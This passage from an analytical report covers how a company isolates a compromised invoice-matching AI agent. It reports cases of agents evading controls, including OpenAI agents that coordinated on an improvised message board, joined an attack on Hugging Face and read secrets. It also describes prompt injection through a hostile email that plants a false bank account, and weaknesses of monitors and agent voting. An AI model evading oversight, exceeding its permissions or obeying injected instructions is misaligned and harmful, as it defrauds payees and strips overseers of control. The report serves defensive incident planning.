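- **Payments already sent** are too late to hold. Staff should compare them with the original invoices and ask the bank to recall any that look wrong.
- **Payments from earlier, checked results** can go ahead if the supplier's details haven't changed.
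- **The reporter's summary** can go out without the matcher's figures, or with a clear note that they are provisional.
- **Invoices that the reader has extracted** can wait in a queue. The reader doesn't depend on the matcher, but it may have passed on the hostile email, so a substitute shouldn't treat its output as proven.

Operators can easily overlook the payer's context. If the payer read the matcher's messages that morning, it may have taken in a hostile instruction along with the false account number. The operator should save the payer's context for the investigators, start a new session and load only work that is safe to continue. If the old session stays open, the false number could return even after the list of payments is fixed.

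Without records of where each memory entry came from, the operator has to choose which invoices to hold by time, which is quicker but delays many good ones. If the payer has prepared 60 payments since nine and only three used a changed account number, this also delays the other 57. The matcher could have made a different error in some of those, so staff should check the most valuable ones before releasing the rest.

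### What the laboratory tasks leave untested

A company can learn fairly little from the published experiments about how its other agents would manage a morning without the matcher. Huang et al. and Jia et al. left the faulty agent running. Wang et al. and Wu et al. silenced suspected agents, but mainly in question-answering teams whose members could cover for one another.

Those tests also had nothing like the noon payment run, and their accuracy scores don't measure idle time, duplicate payments or the hours staff spend on held work. The tests end when the agents give an answer, so they don't cover what happens when a cleared agent returns to a pipeline with a long queue.

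*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce by waiting for them on a live system. Researchers therefore cause them deliberately, a practice known as fault injection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disturb model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and that keeps matching records of normal and disturbed runs for developers to compare. Its support for faults in memory, workflow and coordination is still in development, and those are the faults an isolated matcher would mostly cause.

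The company could fill some of the gap by extending its stand-down drill. In the test copy of the pipeline, it could isolate the matcher at ten and keep the other three agents under a normal load until the backlog is gone. It could then measure how many correct payments went out by noon, how many went out twice, how many used results that should have been on hold, and how long the queue took to clear. Repeating the drill with the substitute running and the same hostile email in the inbox would show whether the substitute is as independent as the company hopes.

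## Who or what should give the order

A rehearsed plan for isolating the matcher is of little use if nobody knows who is allowed to start it. Confusion about whether to end a training run helped prolong OpenAI's September 2026 incident. The invoice company has six possible triggers, which are people, programs or rules that can decide to start the isolation. In the table, the matcher's business owner is the manager responsible for invoice processing.

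| Trigger | Speed | Information it has | How it can go wrong | Who answers for the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security analyst | Minutes on duty, hours otherwise | Logs from the harness and outside services | Dismisses a real alert after many false ones | The analyst and the head of security |
| Business owner | Minutes to hours | The suppliers, the deadlines and the cost of delay | Hesitates to stop work the owner is responsible for | The owner |
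| Automatic monitor | Seconds | Whatever logs the company feeds it | False or provoked alarms, or hostile text aimed at it | Whoever approved its rules |
| Orchestrator | Seconds | Every agent's tasks and results | Mistakes a slow agent for a compromised one, or follows a hostile instruction itself | Whoever runs the pipeline |
| Vote of the other agents | Seconds to minutes | Messages and shared memory | Most voters share the same error | Nobody, unless the company names someone |
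| Model or platform provider | Seconds once it decides | Model inputs and outputs, often across many customers | Stops sound agents along with the suspect | The provider, within its contract |

The analyst can see from the logs that the new account number came from an email, but probably doesn't know whether the supplier was planning to change banks. The owner can phone the supplier and ask, but also has to explain any late payments, and so has a reason to hope the alarm is false. It seems sensible to let either of them order isolation alone but require both to approve a release.

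An orchestrator can act quickly because it only has to stop giving the matcher work. If it is ordinary code with fixed rules, it is effectively another monitor. If it runs on a language model, a hostile instruction in the matcher's results can reach it too, and it might then isolate the uncompromised agents and keep the compromised one working. An orchestrator of this kind could still request isolation, but it shouldn't be able to prevent or lift it.

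IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should activate the kill switch when AI is built into business software. A provider may notice the same attack on many customers before any of them does. But as TechRadar points out, a provider can record what an agent called, while only the customer can find out what the call did. For example, the provider may have a record of a call that changed an account, but wouldn't know that the account belongs to a supplier due for payment at noon.

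A provider's stop can also affect far more than one agent. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security argues that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models. A contract could at least specify when the provider may act and how quickly it must notify the customer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities.

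### The case for automatic triggers

Participants in that workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. ETN reports that Check Point wants hijacked agents stopped automatically for the same reason. CISA has also called for faster containment of intrusions that involve AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

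The number of actions is as big a problem as their speed. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises research by BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, in which coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks. At five seconds per command, reading them all would take about 1,780 hours, or 11 people working full time for those four weeks. People can therefore check only a small selection, which software has to choose.

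Investigations are slower still. In a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware, reported in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, nine in ten IT leaders thought they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. An operator who waits to assess the damage before giving the order will usually give it late.

Automatic rules can be simple. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests that a gateway look for sudden jumps in the rate of calls, unusually large data requests and repeated refusals. ASIS International's *How to Set Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* proposes suspending an agent's privileges immediately in any of three cases:

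- The agent's logic deviates by more than 15% from its historical baseline.
- The agent tries to process data that the company has marked as a trap.
- The agent can't resolve a conflict between two core safety instructions.

The trap is the most convincing of these rules because an uncompromised agent should rarely have a reason to touch the marked data. A 15% deviation in reasoning means little until someone defines how to measure it, and an uncompromised invoice-matching agent might well exceed 15% on an unusual invoice.

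### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Computer security already uses automatic triggers for containment. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. If the evidence points strongly enough to an attack in progress, Defender can contain a computer or disable a user account without waiting for an analyst.

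According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can exempt particular accounts and devices from automatic action beforehand, and analysts can review and undo the actions the software takes. The software makes the urgent decision, but the security team is still responsible for investigating the attack and bringing the affected computers back into service.

The documentation attributes the feature's accuracy to high-quality signals and a high signal-to-noise ratio. For agents, the company would want to know what share of those isolated automatically were actually compromised. Suppose it wants that share to be 99%, that 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised and that the detector catches 95% of those. Among a million agents, the detector would catch 950 compromised ones, so it could wrongly flag only about ten of the 999,000 uncompromised ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%.

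The best false-alarm rate in the *StepShield* tests of coding agents was 0.9%, almost a thousand times higher. Combining several kinds of evidence, as Defender does, would help, but the record of known attacks to learn from is much shorter for agents. For now, the precedent supports automatic holds that an operator can quickly lift better than it supports automatic shutdowns of whole pipelines.

### The case for human authorisation

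People who want a human to give the order usually worry most about disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if triggered "too aggressively or without clear standards". CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard also wants a person to decide.

Serious incidents may be so rare that automatic stops would mostly affect agents that are working properly. According to Lebanon24, one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would have raised about 141 false alarms, compared with six real incidents. The true number could be higher, since a laboratory can disclose only the incidents it has found.

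A person who orders an isolation can be held accountable, because they can explain the decision and the company can ask whether it was reasonable. When software gives the order, responsibility for consequences such as a missed payment passes to whoever approved its rules. The company should record that person's name, the version of the rule and the evidence that triggered it, so that departments can't blame each other after a bad automatic decision.

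People with the authority to give the order can still judge badly. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need on 27 June to stop the agents with the improvised message board, and the paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused few of the dangerous commands. A person helps most when the alert raises a question they can answer, such as whether the supplier really changed banks.

### Letting the other agents vote

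The reader, payer and reporter could also vote on whether to isolate the matcher. A vote avoids giving one program the power to isolate any agent, and the voters already exchange work with the matcher. But the vote can produce the wrong result if most of the voters are compromised or mistaken.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied the underlying problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They asked how a group can reach agreement when some members may fail in any way at all, including by telling different members different things. Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f such faults. The same bound applies when replies can be arbitrarily late, and the reason is easier to follow in that case:

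1. Out of n members, f may never reply, so the group must be able to decide after n − f replies.
2. The missing members may be sound but slow. All f faulty members may then be among those that replied, which leaves n − 2f sound replies.
3. The sound replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, and therefore n > 3f.

The four invoice agents could therefore tolerate one arbitrary fault. The company can relax the requirement by having a trusted program outside the agents collect one vote from each. If every vote arrives, a simple majority is enough, and 2f + 1 voters can tolerate f faults. Four agents would still tolerate only one fault, but five would tolerate two.

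These bounds don't help if most of the voters fail together. If seven agents vote and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the suspect, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.3% of votes. But if all seven run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

Language models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree about 33% of the time. More accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies, so mixing suppliers helps less than one might hope.

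Agents that talk before they vote can also mislead one another. In the INFA-Guard experiments, when some agents in an undefended group received misleading prompts, the majority was often wrong. In the invoice pipeline, the reader might have passed on the false account number and the payer might have taken it from shared memory. Both would then judge the matcher's work to be normal.

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a bad majority can occur outside a laboratory quiz. Under the 3f + 1 bound, a group of 1,200 agents can tolerate at most 399 arbitrary faults. Nobody asked these agents to vote on one another, but it would be unwise to rely on such a group to isolate its own members.

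The invoice company would do better to use the other agents as a source of reports. If the payer's harness reports that an account number differs from the one on the last paid invoice, ordinary code can check this without trusting the payer's opinion. A vote based only on the agents' opinions should carry little weight.

### The US agencies' practices for AI incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes advice on when to shut agents down and who may restart them. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.) The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

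The agencies want organisations to make the main decisions before an incident. Organisations should write a policy that sets a response to each defined scenario, and build software to enforce it automatically. Organisations should also define how to score an incident's severity, and be able to block, contain or terminate agent activity quickly.

Shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review adds that during an incident, the affected runs should shut down automatically and similar agents should pause. Pausing similar agents makes sense if they share a model or a weakness, since another may do the same thing before anyone finds the cause.

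Including monitor outages matters because an attacker could otherwise disable the matcher's monitor and commit fraud while the matcher kept working. But monitors also crash for ordinary reasons. At the invoice company, the gateway could respond to a short outage by holding new payment details and outgoing messages, and stop the matcher completely only if the monitor stayed down or showed signs of tampering. A laboratory testing agents with strong hacking skills has good reason to stop them as soon as a monitor goes down.

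The practices set a high bar for restarting agents. By the National Law Review's account, the organisation should first:

- rebuild the system from versions of the model, harness and tools that it has verified;
- fix or report the weaknesses that the agents exploited;
- check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work;
- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
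- write down the decision to resume and the risk that remains.

Senior leadership must be satisfied with that risk before work resumes. Senior leaders can also postpone a launch or pay for repairs, which an analyst on duty usually can't. But they may rely heavily on information from the team that wants to restart, so the independent outside auditors that the practices call for are useful here. One risk assessment can cover several runs, so leaders don't need to approve every restart separately.

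The invoice company needs a lighter version of the full list for false alarms. If the supplier confirms the new account and the logs contain nothing else unusual, the analyst and the owner can release the matcher within minutes. If the matcher was compromised, they should follow something closer to the full list. The security executive writing in TechRadar adds that the customer should review every permission before turning an agent back on, and should treat a vendor's assurance that it has fixed the model as only a first step.

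### Why the definition leaves out prompt injection

The agencies define an SI control incident as one where agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If the matcher changes an account number because an adversary hid an instruction in an email, the action counts as instructed, even though the operator never wanted it.

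The exclusion follows from how NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. Security teams already have guidance for attacks by outsiders. The agencies wrote the practices for a newer problem, in which an agent breaks its limits with no attacker involved. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system on its own initiative.

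The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot because companies using agents face the excluded kind of attack. It also objects that the practices tell organisations to monitor the model, harness, host and network, but omit the identity systems that record which credentials an agent used.

A BeyondTrust expert makes a more practical objection in a sponsored article that Lebanon24 summarises. During an incident, responders usually don't know why the agent acted. They do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so they should first establish whose credentials the agent used.

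This objection is persuasive for isolation, because blocking the matcher's messages makes sense whatever made it go wrong. The distinction matters more later, when the company chooses a repair and decides which authorities to notify. NIST may narrow the gap by updating its incident-response guide. MeriTalk reports that the institute is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It has set no deadline.

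### What the law requires

US lawmakers have focused on the developer's ability to stop a model. In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to halt them. According to ITPro, the bill also covers throttling and suspension, so a developer could respond to some dangers without switching a model off.

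A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, has a similar aim. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, and Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate House bill with the same name eight days later. ITPro warned afterwards that it could be months before any such bill became law. Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents.

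These bills would do little to decide who isolates the matcher. A developer's switch works on a model or service that many customers share, while the invoice company needs to stop one agent without stopping the other three. A legal duty to have a switch also doesn't specify when to use it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* argues that a business giving AI the authority to act must establish who can intervene, how quickly and with what consequences.

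Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

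The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet and probably wouldn't cover an ordinary invoice-matching agent, but they are still a useful model. Under them, the provider builds the means to stop the system, and the organisation using it appoints someone who may stop it. Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, but it doesn't forbid software from stopping it first. It also mentions a safe state, which matters for an agent that might be halfway through changing a supplier's record.

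### Dividing the decision between software and people

A common compromise is to let software take mild, reversible steps by itself but leave it to people to take severe steps or restore access. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code comes close to this, since it brings in a person only after repeated blocks. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends both automatic cutoffs when agents fail and rehearsed instructions that staff can carry out even if the agents' own infrastructure is down.

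Other proposals divide the decision between people and software differently. CrowdStrike wants a person to authorise both cutting off an agent and restoring it. Check Point wants software to stop a hijacked agent outright, and the US agencies want software to shut down affected runs. The proposals differ partly because they concern different kinds of agents. Stopping a test run wastes a laboratory's time and computing, while stopping an invoice pipeline also delays payments to outsiders.

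Adding a person's response time to the earlier decision rule shows why mild steps are easier to automate. If a person takes t minutes to respond and a compromised agent does h dollars of harm per minute, an automatic step averts h × t. With p again the probability of compromise and d the cost of the step if the agent is sound, acting automatically is worthwhile when:

p × h × t > (1 − p) × d

Let p be 4.5% and t be 15 minutes. If holding the matcher's messages until the person responds costs $20, an automatic hold is worthwhile when a compromised matcher would do more than about $28 of harm per minute. If stopping and restarting all four agents costs $400, the harm has to exceed about $566 per minute. The dollar figures are invented, but they illustrate why severe automatic steps are easier to justify when the agent is fast and capable and the person is slow to respond.

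The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, but most of the matcher's harm would come at noon. The company can avoid depending on a fast reply by making the payer skip any payment to a changed account until someone confirms it.

For the invoice company, the division might look like this:

| Step | Who may order it | If nobody responds | Who may lift it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse one risky tool call | The tool gateway | The refusal stands | The gateway allows a safer call |
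| Hold messages and hide recent memory entries | The monitor, the analyst or the owner | Ordinary invoices go through after a set time, but changed payment details stay on hold | The analyst, or the owner after phoning the supplier |
| Isolate the matcher fully | The analyst or the owner | The monitor may order it after a second, independent signal | The analyst and the owner together |
| Stop all four agents | The head of finance, on the analyst's advice | A named deputy decides | The head of finance, after the checks for a restart |

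The time limit in the second row lets software release some work, which seems acceptable for a mild hold that software imposed. Letting an isolation lapse would be a mistake if a person had ordered it on good evidence.

The OpenAI incidents give this arrangement mixed support. If an automatic hold had been applied on 27 June, staff would have had to approve the agents' return to work rather than just decide not to stop them, and they might have looked more closely at the message board. But those agents were very good at getting around controls, and a mild hold might not have contained them.

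The 19 July response is a stronger argument against always waiting for a person, because agents read secrets in the hours before staff began stopping the runs. For agents with that much skill and access, the US agencies' automatic shutdown looks like the better rule. But in the September run, the automatic stop didn't work as expected and a person still had to decide, so even a company that automates severe steps needs someone on duty who knows how to carry them out by hand.

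That person's authority also needs testing. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends a shutdown drill in which an authorised employee gives the order. The invoice company should hold one of its stand-down drills on a weekend, with the usual analyst and the owner both unreachable, to find out whether the deputy knows the decision has passed to them.
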